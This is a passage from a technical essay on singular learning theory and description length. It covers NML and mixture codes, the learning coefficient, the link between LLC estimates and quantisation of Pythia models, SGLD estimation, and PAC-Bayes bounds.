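plus a remainder that vanishes as n grows. V is the volume that Balasubramanian used to count distinguishable distributions, the integral of √det J over the parameter space. For the coin, the formula gives 3.65 bits at n = 100, against an exact value of 3.72.

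The formula can be derived by grouping datasets by their best-fitting setting. NML divides by a sum over all datasets of the probability that each dataset's own best-fitting setting gives it. The group at w contributes the probability density, at w, of the estimate computed from data generated by w. In a regular model, this estimate is approximately Gaussian around w with covariance J⁻¹/n, so its density at w is approximately (n/2π)^(d/2)·√det J. Integrating this density over all w gives the formula.

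Every step requires regularity. The grouping requires a single best-fitting setting for each dataset, and *Exact Calculation of Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code Length Using Fourier Analysis* (2018) lists this condition explicitly. The condition fails in the trough, where the second weight has no effect and a line of settings fits equally well. The Gaussian approximation also fails in the one-weight model with mean w³. If the true mean is 0, the estimated mean is off by about n^(−1/2), so the estimated weight is off by about n^(−1/6) and its distribution is not close to a Gaussian at any n. V is zero in the trough, so the formula breaks down there, as Balasubramanian's does.

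The simple two-part code needs regularity for a different reason. It rounds every weight to a spacing of about 1/√n, which is the right precision in every direction for a regular model. For a singular model the code is still valid, but it wastes digits on weights that the data hardly constrain.

### Stochastic complexity

The mixture code's length is the easiest to extend to singular models because the code needs no estimate and no rounding. Watanabe's papers often call the free energy "stochastic complexity", a term that Rissanen used for code lengths. In singular learning theory, it is the length of the Bayesian mixture code, so the free energy formula is a theorem about that code. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, writes the stochastic complexity as the divergence between the true distribution of the n samples and the evidence, which is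 the redundancy of the mixture code. This redundancy has the same leading terms as before, λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n, plus a bounded term.

The code is also prequential, because the evidence is a product of predictive probabilities, each computed from the posterior given the earlier data. Kurumadani gives the average excess loss of the prediction after n samples as λ/n, plus smaller terms. Adding λ/1 + λ/2 + … + λ/n gives about λ·log n. So the redundancy is the total excess loss from predictions the learner made before it had seen enough data.

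Reduced-rank regression is one singular model for which λ is known exactly. It is a linear regression whose coefficient matrix is a product of two smaller matrices, which makes it a two-layer linear network. Suppose it has ten inputs, five hidden units, ten outputs, Gaussian noise and no biases, so that it has 100 weights. Inserting any invertible 5 × 5 matrix between the layers, followed by its inverse, leaves the function unchanged, so only 75 dimensions of the weight space affect the output at a typical setting. If the true coefficient matrix has rank below five, even fewer dimensions count. Aoyagi's formula gives the following values of λ. The redundancies are for a million samples and omit the bounded term.

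| Rank of the true matrix | λ | m | Redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 2 | 435 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 1 | 508 |
| 3 | 32 | 1 | 638 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 1 | 747 |
| BIC, for any rank | 50 | 1 | 997 |

(The outputs are real numbers, which the sender has to round, but rounding them finely adds the same length whether or not the sender knows the true distribution, so it cancels in the redundancy.)

When the true matrix has rank 5, the highest the model can represent, λ is 75/2, which matches the classical count after removing the 25 redundant dimensions. At lower rank the two differ. For a true matrix of rank 1, the classical count is still 37.5, but λ is 25.5 because many more settings of the weights come close to the truth. The overhead of a given architecture therefore depends on the true function, which cannot happen in a regular model at leading order.

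### Normalised maximum likelihood does not see the weights

There seems to be no general theorem that gives a similar formula for NML in singular models, with λ in place of d/2, and little is known about NML for neural networks beyond the difficulty of computing it. By definition, NML uses only the best fit to each dataset. It therefore depends on which distributions the model contains and not on how many weight settings produce each one, so degeneracy in the weights cannot shorten the code.

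The cross has mean output w₁·w₂ and contains exactly the Gaussians with variance ½ and mean between −1 and 1. These form a regular one-parameter family when parameterized by the mean. For a million samples, NML has a regret of 7.0 nats for every dataset whose average lies in that range. The regret of the mixture code with uniform weights depends on the average, because products of two uniform weights are more often close to 0 than close to 1.

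| Average of the data | Mixture regret (nats) | NML regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The mixture saves two nats at 0 by using more nats for datasets with larger averages. Every prior spread smoothly over the weights can save some nats at singular points, but no code can be shorter than NML for all datasets. So the learning coefficient measures the redundancy of codes that give each distribution a share of the weight space, and it doesn't depend on the family of distributions alone.

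### Counting directions with the Fisher matrix

Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, tried to adapt the classical formula to neural networks without using λ. That formula is the sum of a fit term, (D/2)·log(n/2π) for D weights, and log V. They give two reasons why it does not work for networks. The Fisher matrix of a network is singular, which makes log V difficult to evaluate. The middle term also penalises deep networks so heavily that the formula should favour shallow ones, although deep networks generalise well.

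They replace D with the local dimensionality, the rank of the Fisher matrix at a given setting of the weights. This is the number of independent directions in which a small move changes the distribution at first order, and it can vary from one setting to another. They argue that the network can be described near a given setting with only that many parameters. They use this to build a description length and conclude that singularity can contribute a "negative complexity", so that a model becomes simpler as its number of parameters grows.

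The rank gives the right count in the trough, where both it and 2λ are 1. But it ignores any direction in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically. In the model with mean w³, the rank at w = 0 is 0, while 2λ is 1/3. In Kurumadani's two-coin example, where both coins are fair, the rank is 1 and 2λ is 3/2. At the centre of the cross, the rank is 0 and 2λ is 1. Using half the rank as the overhead can therefore give less than the volume law does, and at the centre of the cross it would give none.

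The claim about negative complexity has a counterpart in the mixture code. If a model's mean is a single weight and the true mean is 0, multiplying that weight by a second one lowers the penalty from 7.0 nats to 5.0, but it also lengthens the codes for averages near 1.

### A two-part code for singular models

Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code can match the redundancy of the mixture code by rounding distributions instead of weights. The steps of the proof show where the λ comes from and how large the "bounded term" can be.

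Fix a tolerance ε. The sender and the receiver use the same procedure to build a finite list of distributions from the model, chosen so that every distribution in the model is within a KL divergence of ε of some entry. They then give each entry p* a codeword according to the room it takes up in the weight space. Let V(p*) be the volume of all weight settings whose distribution is within ε of p*. The codeword for p* has length

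log(total volume / V(p*)).

This gives p* a probability equal to its share of the weight space, by the code-length rule. An entry that needs very precise weights has a small share, so it gets a long codeword.

The regions around neighbouring entries overlap, so the shares can add up to more than 1, in which case no code has the corresponding lengths. The paper acknowledges this gap in a footnote. It treats the shares as approximate and argues that a careful choice of entries keeps the error small. A cruder fix, dividing every share by the maximum number of regions that overlap at any point, is also enough for the theorem. If the entries are not too close together, this number is limited, and the division lengthens each codeword by a constant.

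To send a dataset, the sender finds the distribution in the model that fits it best, looks up the closest entry on the list, and transmits its codeword followed by the data encoded with that entry. The redundancy has two parts:

log(total volume / V(p*)) + the sum of log(q(xᵢ)/p*(xᵢ)) over the data

where q is the true distribution. The second part is the cost of using p* instead of q. If ε equals a/n for some constant a, this cost stays bounded as n grows, for three reasons. The best-fitting distribution is itself only about 1/n away from q in KL divergence, by a theorem of Watanabe's. Rounding it to the list adds at most about a/n more. And the random fluctuation of the sum has a variance of about n times the divergence, which is also bounded.

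Choosing ε involves a trade-off like the one for the coin's grid. Making ε c times larger shortens the codeword by λ·log c nats, but a tolerance of ε adds up to n·ε nats to the encoded data. Counting only these two terms, the total λ·log(1/ε) + n·ε is smallest at ε = λ/n, so the best tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A finer list would only record noise, because the best-fitting distribution is already about 1/n away from the truth.

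The volume law gives the size of the near-optimal set around q, but the codeword depends on the volume around p*, and p* moves with the data. In a singular model, volumes around a singular point shrink at a different rate from volumes around its neighbours. However, p* is so close to q, within about 1/n, that at this tolerance the region around either point lies inside a region around the other with a slightly larger tolerance. The two volumes therefore differ by at most a constant factor, and the codeword length and the redundancy are both λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n plus a bounded term.

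Kurumadani's example with two coins meets the conditions if the biases stay away from 0 and 1. Near the true distribution, the excess loss is approximately θ₁² + 8·θ₂⁴, where θ₂ controls how far apart the biases are. At a tolerance of 1/n, with n equal to one million, θ₁ can be off by 0.001 and θ₂ by 0.019. Ignoring constants, it takes about 10 bits to specify θ₁ to that precision and about 5 to specify θ₂, for a total of ¾·log₂ n, or 15 bits. A regular model with two parameters would need 20 bits.

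The gap is wider for a larger model. With 1,000 parameters and a million samples, a regular model has a redundancy of about 9,970 bits, or ten bits per parameter. A singular model of the same size with λ = 50 has a redundancy of about 1,000 bits. This value of λ would arise, for example, if the data constrained 100 of the weights in the ordinary way and the other 900 had no effect. A multiplicity of 2 would lower the singular model's redundancy by 3.8 bits.

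These are leading terms, and the remaining term is bounded as n grows but not as the number of parameters grows. In the classical formula for 1,000 parameters, −(d/2)·log 2π is −1,326 bits, and log V can add or subtract much more. So the ten-to-one ratio between the two models is an estimate of how their complexities grow with log n, and the ratio of their total complexities at a million samples could be different.

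The code also helps explain the earlier crossover between solutions A and B. Because B has a higher LLC, the sender needs more bits to specify its weights, but sends them only once, while B's lower loss reduces the bits needed for every sample.

### What the theorem assumes

One code works for every true distribution in the model, and neither the sender nor the receiver needs to know λ. The theorem assumes that the samples are independent, that the true distribution is in the model, that there are finitely many possible outcomes, and that every distribution in the model gives each outcome at least some fixed positive probability. It also requires the conditions of the volume law, which ReLU networks may not meet. Urdshals and colleagues regard the finite set of outcomes as a convenience that one could drop. The lower bound on probabilities is not hard to satisfy, since a network that ends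 in a softmax and has bounded weights and inputs keeps every class's probability above some fixed positive value.

Assuming independence is a more serious problem for language models, because the tokens in a text depend on each other. The paper suggests treating each stretch of text as long as the model's context window as one sample. It describes this as reasonable for pretraining, but says the framework does not yet explain what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add, or the model's abilities in long exchanges.

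This suggestion has a drawback that the theorem's statement does not show. The outcomes are then all possible stretches of text, and the constants in the proof grow with the inverse of the smallest probability that the model gives to any of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and stretches of 2,048 tokens, that probability can be at most 50,000^(−2048). The comparison between the regions around p* and q then allows a codeword that is longer by about 22,000·λ nats, while the term λ·log n is only about 20·λ for half a billion stretches of text. The actual overhead is probably far smaller, but showing that would take a better argument.

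Like the free energy formula, the theorem also assumes that the true distribution is in the model, which is unlikely. For a language model trained on text, the theorem is therefore an analogy with good mathematical support. The same paper separately investigates, through experiments, whether the learning coefficient predicts how far an actual trained network can be compressed.

The code is impractical for compression, since the sender would have to find the best fit in the whole model and compute the volume around each entry on the list. Its codewords are also short for whatever distributions the architecture makes easy to represent, so calling those distributions simple because their codewords are short risks being circular.

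The sender transmits neither the architecture nor the procedure for building the list, because the receiver already has both. Sending them would add a fixed number of bits, which does not matter in the limit but can decide a comparison at a given n. In the example with a million samples, the singular model's advantage is about 9,000 bits. That advantage would disappear if the singular model's architecture took 9,000 more bits to describe than the regular model's, which is roughly a kilobyte of program code.

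## Do networks with a smaller learning coefficient compress further?

The code in the theorem is impractical, but rounding a network's weights also compresses it. Engineers rely on this method, called quantisation, because a language model needs a quarter of the memory if each weight takes 4 bits instead of 16. If a small local learning coefficient (LLC) means that the weights can be imprecise, then networks with a smaller LLC should tolerate coarser rounding. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints (copies of the weights from many points in training). Within each training run, the estimated LLC correlated closely with the precision that the weights need. However, this does not confirm the formula that led them to expect the correlation, and much of the correlation may be an effect of training time.

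### From volume to grid spacing

Rounding every weight to a grid with spacing h moves the network to a point in the cube of side h centred on the original weights. If the whole cube lies inside the near-optimal set at tolerance ε, rounding raises the loss by at most ε.

Nobody knows the shape of the near-optimal set of a large network, so Urdshals and colleagues replace this condition with one about volumes. They require only that the cell, with a volume of about h^d for d weights, be no larger than the near-optimal set. By the volume law, without its constant and its logarithm, this means h^d ≤ ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. The coarsest grid that satisfies the condition has h = ε^(λ/d). It has about 1/h levels for each weight, and naming one of 1/h levels takes log₂(1/h) bits, so

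bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A regular model needs another half a bit per weight each time the tolerance is halved, and a singular model needs less.

The weak step is the volume condition, which Urdshals and colleagues call a "surrogate" for the real one. A grid cell can have the same volume as the near-optimal set without fitting inside it. In the trough from the first section, where the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the near-optimal set at ε = 10⁻⁴ is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square with the same area has sides of 0.2. With that grid spacing, rounding can move w₁ by 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The spacing has to be 0.02, which takes 100 levels between −1 and 1, or 6.6 bits per weight, while the formula gives 3.3.

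The formula would be right if each weight could have its own precision, because w₁ would then get 6.6 bits and w₂ none, an average of 3.3. But a grid with the same spacing for every weight has to be fine enough for the most sensitive one. At the centre of the cross, where the loss is w₁²·w₂², a square with sides of 0.2 does fit, because w₁·w₂ is at most 0.01 inside it, so 3.3 bits per weight are enough. The trough and the centre of the cross both have an LLC of 1/2, so the LLC alone does not determine how fine a uniform grid has to be.

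The paper treats the cubic cell as a ball of diameter h, which causes a further problem in high dimensions. If a network has a million weights, the cube's corners are 1,000 times the ball's radius from the centre, and rounding typically moves the network almost 600 times that radius. So even if the ball fits inside the near-optimal set, the rounded network can lie well outside the set.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

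Testing the formula requires the LLC of a trained language model, which nobody can calculate exactly, so Lau and colleagues proposed estimating it by random sampling. Their estimator adapts Watanabe's result that the average excess loss is about λ/(nβ) over a posterior flattened by raising the likelihood to a power β, called the inverse temperature.

A single weight shows why this works. If the loss rises quadratically with the weight, its average excess under the flattened posterior is 1/(2nβ), however steep the curve is, because a steeper curve confines the weight to a narrower range. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing. Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore counts one half for every constrained weight, as λ does. The estimator is

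λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)),

where w* is the trained network and the average runs over settings w drawn with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ · Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²).

This density is a Gibbs posterior, a prior reweighted by the exponential of the negative loss. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and a larger γ keeps the draws closer to them, which makes the estimate local.

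The draws usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned variant, which adapts the step size to each weight, with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. They ran four chains, each with 200 steps for models with fewer than a billion weights and 100 steps for larger ones, on batches of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The step size ranged from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3·10⁻⁶ for the largest. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 data-centre GPU.

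These chains are short. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also used nβ = 30, but ran eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. Its γ was 0.01, so its draws were held much less tightly to the trained network.

### Rounding the Pythia models

In the experiment, Urdshals and colleagues round each weight to the nearest of several evenly spaced values from −a to a, including 0, so any weight outside that range becomes −a or a. For each number of values, they search for the a that gives the lowest loss. They count a grid of k − 1 values as having k levels, so each weight takes log₂ k bits.

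As the grid gets coarser, the loss rises slowly until the increase reaches about 0.5 nats per token, then steeply, so they chose 0.5 as the tolerance. This is a large loss of quality, since the network then assigns the correct next token, on a geometric average, only 61% of the probability it did before. The smallest k that keeps the increase within 0.5 is the critical number of levels, and a network with a higher critical number is less compressible.

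In each Pythia model tested, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, the critical number of levels rose with the LLC estimate during training, and a straight line fit a range of checkpoints with an R² of at least 0.98. Tolerances other than 0.5 gave curves of similar shape.

However, the fits do not cover all of training. The checkpoints start at step 2,000 and stop at step 90,000 of Pythia's 143,000, because the original runs appeared unstable later on. The rounding procedure also failed at step 90,000 for two of the smallest models. The paper leaves some of the remaining checkpoints out of the linear fits, without a rule for choosing them, so an R² of 0.98 describes the straight part of each curve.

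Urdshals and colleagues repeated the comparison with other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights.

| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the best limit a | Critical number of levels rises linearly over part of training |
| Rounding, with a set to the largest weight | Critical number of levels rises, but straight lines fit less well |
| Factorising weight matrices | Critical size mostly rises; flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model |
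| Noise proportional to each weight | Tolerable noise mostly falls |
| Noise of the same size for all weights | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads | Loss curves too rugged to compare |

Factorising replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. For example, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has about 1.05 million entries, but keeping only 128 singular values reduces this to about 262,000 numbers, a quarter as many. The paper factorises selected layers, but not the first and last layers or the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. In the small models, those two matrices hold most of the weights, so factorising the rest saves little regardless of the LLC.

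The noise results are mixed. When the noise added to each weight is proportional to that weight, tolerance falls as the LLC estimate rises, as expected. This pattern doesn't hold when the noise is the same size for every weight, and Urdshals and colleagues suspect that this is because the weights change in size during training. The change in weight size also matters for the LLC estimate, because the estimator's γ term has the same strength for every weight.

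To remove attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, they set randomly chosen heads to zero and retrained the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. They did not plot a critical value against the LLC because the loss curves were too irregular.

### The formula at a tolerance of 0.5

The correlation has the direction that the formula predicts, but the numbers do not match. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and λ is at most d/2, so the formula gives at most half a bit per weight. The coarsest possible grid in the experiment has the values −a, 0 and a, which the paper counts as four levels, or two bits per weight. So no network in the experiment could have matched the formula.

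The mismatch is much larger with the estimates themselves. The paper describes its LLC estimates as in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of weights. If the estimate for a model with a billion weights rises from 100 to 200, the formula adds a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. Going from 10 levels to 12, the smallest possible step in the experiment, adds 0.26 bits per weight.

Most of the missing bits are probably in the constant of the volume law, which the derivation drops. Take a regular model in which the loss has the same curvature H in every direction. Rounding to a spacing of h gives each weight an error with variance h²/12, so it raises the loss by about d·H·h²/24. Setting this equal to ε gives

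log₂(1/h) = ½ · log₂(1/ε) + ½ · log₂(d·H/24).

The formula keeps only the first term, which is half a bit at ε = 0.5, while the second term is 7.7 bits if d·H is a million. The first term eventually dominates as ε goes to zero, but an increase of half a nat is far from that limit.

The same calculation gives another possible explanation for the correlation. Suppose 2λ weights have curvature H and the rest are free. Rounding then raises the loss by about λ·H·h²/12, so the number of levels needed to keep that rise fixed grows like √λ. A network with twice the LLC needs 1.4 times as many levels, however many free weights it has. In this simple model, networks with a smaller LLC are more compressible, but only if the curvature of the constrained weights stays the same.

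It is also unclear whether k or log₂ k should increase linearly with the LLC. In the formula, the number of bits, log₂ k, is proportional to λ. Urdshals and colleagues describe the critical k itself as increasing linearly with the LLC "as expected", but their introduction refers to compressibility in bits. The R² cannot distinguish the two, because a straight line in k accounts for 99% of the variance in log k if k is spread evenly over a factor of two, and 97% over a factor of four. A relation like √λ would also look nearly straight over a short range. So the data support a correlation between the estimated LLC and compressibility, but not the formula.

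### How far to trust the estimates

The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, for which exact values of λ are known. Lau and colleagues applied it to such networks with up to 100 million parameters, where it can be accurate. They also found that changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum changes the estimates in the direction expected of a complexity measure. No exact value is available for large transformers, so Urdshals and colleagues present compressibility as an independent check on their estimates.

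They acknowledge that SGLD is proven to converge to the right distribution only under conditions that some neural networks don't meet. Their estimates also depend on the inverse temperature β, although in theory that dependence should cancel. Watanabe's theory requires β = 1/log n, and their choice of nβ = 30 would be right for a dataset of only about 150 samples. They say the theoretical value is too unstable to use, so they mainly compare checkpoints of one model under the same settings.

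The step size also matters. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of samplers, tested several step sizes on single attention heads. When the step size is too large, plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong values without warning. The preconditioned variant gave steadier results, and its failures were easy to see.

The size of the Pythia estimates suggests that the sampled networks are far from the trained network. The estimate is nβ times the average increase in loss, so with nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' loss is on average 3.3 nats per token higher than the trained network's, and an estimate of 300 means that it is 10 higher. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats per token. The rounding experiment stops at an increase of 0.5. If these figures are right, the estimates describe networks that have lost much of what they learned,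 whereas the LLC is a property of arbitrarily small increases in loss.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives direct evidence that draws of this kind move too far from the trained weights. Ji, Wang and Sun studied the 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia-1B one at a time and found that SGLD with standard settings moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions. Strengthening the pull toward the trained weights until the draws preserve the predictions does not help, because the draws then reflect the prior and hardly depend on the loss.

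They therefore kept only draws that barely changed the predictions, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats. Within that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and the estimate was the number of directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold that falls as nβ rises. This number grew about 16-fold as the ratio of nβ to γ, in units of each weight's typical size, rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶. It would have levelled off at the LLC if there were a clear gap between constrained and free directions. So for this model the estimate depends on the chosen temperature even where the sampling is sound.

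The estimates from distant draws mainly followed the growth of the loss beyond its quadratic approximation, which took a similar course in all 144 components. But they also tracked the network's learning of one feature of bracket matching, the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. None of the local quantities tracked the learning of this feature.

This suggests a more modest reading of the Pythia result. The estimated LLC probably measures how much the loss rises when SGLD disturbs the weights a lot, and the critical number of levels measures how much it rises when rounding disturbs them. Networks that are sensitive to one disturbance tend to be sensitive to the other. This regularity may be useful for predicting which checkpoints will quantise well, but it does not depend on the volume law.

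### Training time as a shared cause

The estimated LLC and the critical number of levels both rise during training. For all but the smallest Pythia models, the estimated LLC rises smoothly with the training step, and Urdshals and colleagues point out that the critical number of levels looks similar plotted against either one. Engineers had already found that rounding does more harm to a model of a given size the more tokens it has trained on. Two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other, even if they are unrelated.

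Part of the rise in the estimates may follow mechanically from the fall in the trained network's loss. If the SGLD draws ruin the network more or less completely, their loss stays about the same from one checkpoint to the next. The difference between the two losses then grows as the trained network improves, and with nβ = 30 every nat of improvement adds 30 to the estimate. Testing this would require the sampled losses.

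Ji and colleagues' data show how much of a correlation can come from such a shared trend. For each component of Pythia-1B, they compared the total curvature of the loss with the effect of deleting the component. The median rank correlation across checkpoints was 0.59, but it fell to 0.15 after they controlled for the training step, the loss and the scale of the weights. With the same controls, changes in the two quantities from one checkpoint to the next still had a correlation of 0.51, so there was a real connection, but the raw correlation over training was a poor guide to it.

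Urdshals and colleagues do not report such controls, nor an R² for the training step alone. Their smallest models are the most interesting, because the estimated LLC does not rise smoothly in them and so tracks the training step less closely. The fits for these models are also good, but only after the exclusions.

A better test would compare networks trained to the same loss. One could train several copies of a model with different learning rates or batch sizes, which change the estimated LLC, and see whether the copies with lower estimates tolerate coarser rounding. No one seems to have published such a test, or an independent replication of the quantisation result.

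### Other measured description lengths

Researchers measured the description length of trained networks long before they could estimate an LLC. The only published comparisons between such measurements and LLC estimates seem to be in the paper by Urdshals and colleagues, which covers rounding, factorising and added noise.

Hinton and van Camp proposed a variational code for neural networks in 1993. The sender chooses a distribution over weights, usually a separate Gaussian for each weight, and sends a random draw from it, followed by the data encoded with that draw. The random choice can itself carry other information, which the sender subtracts from the bill, so the net cost of the weights is the KL divergence from the chosen distribution to the prior. The total length is

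n · (average loss of the draws) + KL(chosen distribution ‖ prior).

This total exceeds the free energy by the KL divergence from the chosen distribution to the true posterior. A distribution that treats weights as independent cannot match the shape of a curved valley or a crossing, so the gap can be large for a singular model.

A prequential code avoids sending the weights. The sender retrains the network after each part of the data, and the receiver can repeat every step. Blier and Ollivier compared variational and prequential codes in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), and found that deep networks can compress their training data even when the code length includes the parameters. The variational codes compressed surprisingly badly, although they are designed to minimise description length, while the prequential codes did much better.

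The previous section derived a redundancy of λ·log n for the prequential code with exact Bayesian predictions, but there is no such theorem for networks trained by gradient descent. One could measure how the overhead grows with n and compare this with an LLC estimate. However, the length of a prequential code depends on how quickly the network learns from small amounts of data, so two networks that end at equally simple solutions could still have different code lengths.

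Estimates of local volume are closer to the theory. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the prior mass of the region around a trained network where behaviour stays similar to that of the trained network. The negative logarithm of this mass is the length of a codeword for the region, and Scherlis and Belrose interpret it as the network's information content. An earlier estimator was very fast but often gave only a lower bound on the volume, and so an upper bound on the information content. Scherlis and Belrose tighten the bound by using gradient information from the optimiser to decide which directions to sample more often.

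Unlike the LLC, the local volume includes the constant in the volume law. At ε = 10⁻⁴, specifying the near-optimal set takes 6.6 bits for the trough and 4.2 for the cross, although their LLCs are equal. The local volume is therefore more relevant for predicting how far a network can compress at a fixed tolerance. Measuring it at several tolerances would also give an estimate of the LLC from the slope, without SGLD. Scherlis and Belrose found that the information content rises during language-model training, as the estimated LLC does in Pythia, but this agreement is again weak evidence, since almost anything that measures learning will rise with training.

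Research on algorithmic complexity seems to suggest the opposite. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (2026) studies networks whose weights take only two values, so a trained network can be treated as a string of bits. It estimates the string's Kolmogorov complexity with the Block Decomposition Method, which splits the string into small blocks and combines estimates of the length of the shortest program that produces each one. Across many architectures and datasets, these estimates tracked the training loss more closely than entropy did, and the paper concludes that training is a process of compression. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) points out that this method does not scale to deep networks and introduces QuBD to extend the analysis to larger models.

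Training compresses the weights in the binarised-network studies but makes Pythia checkpoints harder to compress, because the two results concern different objects. The binarised-network studies measure the complexity of one exact string of weights. Random binary weights are like coin tosses, so an untrained network starts with very high complexity, and any structure that training adds can only lower it. With rounding, the local volume and the LLC, any weights that perform about as well will do. Almost any random weights perform as well as an untrained network, so it takes very few bits to specify a network that performs equally badly, and the number of bits rises as the network learns. The same training run can therefore make a network simpler by the first measure and more complex by the second.

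## How does prior mass near good solutions bound the error on new data?

A trained network usually does better on its training data than on new data, because training chose the weights to fit those particular examples. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory gives an upper limit on this gap. The limit is smaller if the trained network lies in a region with a lot of prior mass. The size of the near-optimal set, which determined the code lengths in the earlier sections, therefore also affects this limit.

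### From one classifier to a whole prior

Suppose someone chooses a classifier before looking at any data, and then measures its error rate on n independent examples. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives a limit for this case from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

√(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

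For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.2 percentage points. If someone tries 1,000 classifiers and keeps the best, the limit has to hold for all of them at once. Allowing each classifier a failure probability of δ/1000 ensures this and raises the limit to 2.2 points.

The shares of δ don't have to be equal. One can choose a prior p over the classifiers before seeing the data and allow classifier h a failure probability of δ·p(h). The limit for h is then

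√((log(1/p(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

By the code-length rule, log(1/p(h)) is the length of the codeword for h, so classifiers with short codewords have better guarantees.

With continuous weights, every single setting has prior probability zero, and its codeword would be infinitely long. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by replacing the single setting with a distribution ρ over settings. McAllester proved an early version in 1999 for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution ρ satisfies

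average of L(w) ≤ average of Lₙ(w) + √((KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ) + (5/2)·log n + 8) / (2n − 1)),

where both averages are over ρ, L is the population loss, Lₙ is the training loss and φ is the prior. Because the bound holds for every ρ at once, ρ may depend on the data in any way. The prior may not. For example, if KL(ρ‖φ) is 100 nats, n is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, the gap is at most 8.2 percentage points.

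The KL term is again a code length. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes relative entropy coding, a method that roughly achieves this length. The sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate the same sequence of draws from the prior. To transmit any one setting from a region with prior mass 1/1024, the sender finds the first draw that lands there, on average the 1,024th, and sends its position, which takes about ten bits plus a small overhead. For a general ρ, the sender picks a draw by a rule that makes it look like a draw from ρ, and sending its position takes at most KL + log₂(1 + KL) + 5 bits on average, with KL in bits.

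### The near-optimal set in the bound

Let ρ be the prior restricted to the near-optimal set at tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the prior mass of this set. Restricting the prior multiplies its density inside the set by 1/V(ε), so the log ratio of ρ to φ is the same everywhere in the set, and

KL(ρ‖φ) = −log V(ε).

The prior restricted to the set has the smallest KL divergence from the full prior of any distribution supported on the set. With ε = 1/n, the volume law gives a divergence of λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n plus a constant.

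In McAllester's bound, this gives a gap of about √(λ·log n / (2n)), or 0.019 for λ = 50 and a million samples. The square root appears because the measured loss of any one setting fluctuates by about 1/√n. But the difference in loss between two settings measured on the same data can fluctuate much less. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of inputs, the difference between their error rates on 10,000 examples fluctuates by at most 0.001, while each error rate alone can fluctuate by 0.005.

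The Bernstein condition makes this advantage precise. It requires the average squared difference in loss between a setting and the best setting to be at most v times the excess loss, for some constant v. Good settings are then easy to compare with the best one. Under this condition, and for losses between 0 and 1, Alquier's tutorial gives a bound for the Gibbs posterior, the distribution that reweights the prior by the exponential of minus the training loss. With a suitable multiplier on the loss, its average excess loss over datasets is at most

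2 · (average excess loss under ρ + a·KL(ρ‖φ)/n)

for any fixed ρ, where a is the larger of 2v and 1. The learner doesn't need to know the near-optimal set. The Gibbs posterior minimises the sum of the training loss and the KL penalty over all distributions, so it does at least as well on that sum as the restricted prior.

Inserting the restricted prior at ε = 1/n gives about 2aλ·log n / n. For v = 1, λ = 50 and a million samples, this is 0.0028, about a seventh of the earlier value.

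Alquier does a similar calculation with a small ball around the best parameter setting. He assumes only that the loss rises at most linearly with distance from that setting, so the ball's radius must shrink in proportion to ε, and the bound is proportional to d·log n / n for d parameters. If the loss were smooth, the ball could be larger, and d/2 would replace d in the bound. Using the whole near-optimal set instead of a ball would replace d with λ.

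### Why the bound has a log n that Watanabe's error lacks

Watanabe's theory gives an average excess loss of λ/n for Bayesian prediction, which is smaller than the PAC-Bayes bound of λ·log n / n by a factor of 14 at a million samples. Watanabe's result applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, while the PAC-Bayes bound applies to a single random draw from it. In a regular model, a draw scatters around the best estimate as widely as the estimate scatters around the truth, so its average excess loss is d/n instead of d/(2n). This difference doubles the loss but does not explain the factor of log n.

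The logarithm appears because −log V(1/n) is the cost of getting from the whole parameter space to the near-optimal set. As the section on description length showed, this is the total excess loss of all the predictions made while the learner sees n samples, and most of it comes from the early ones. Over the second half of the samples the total is only

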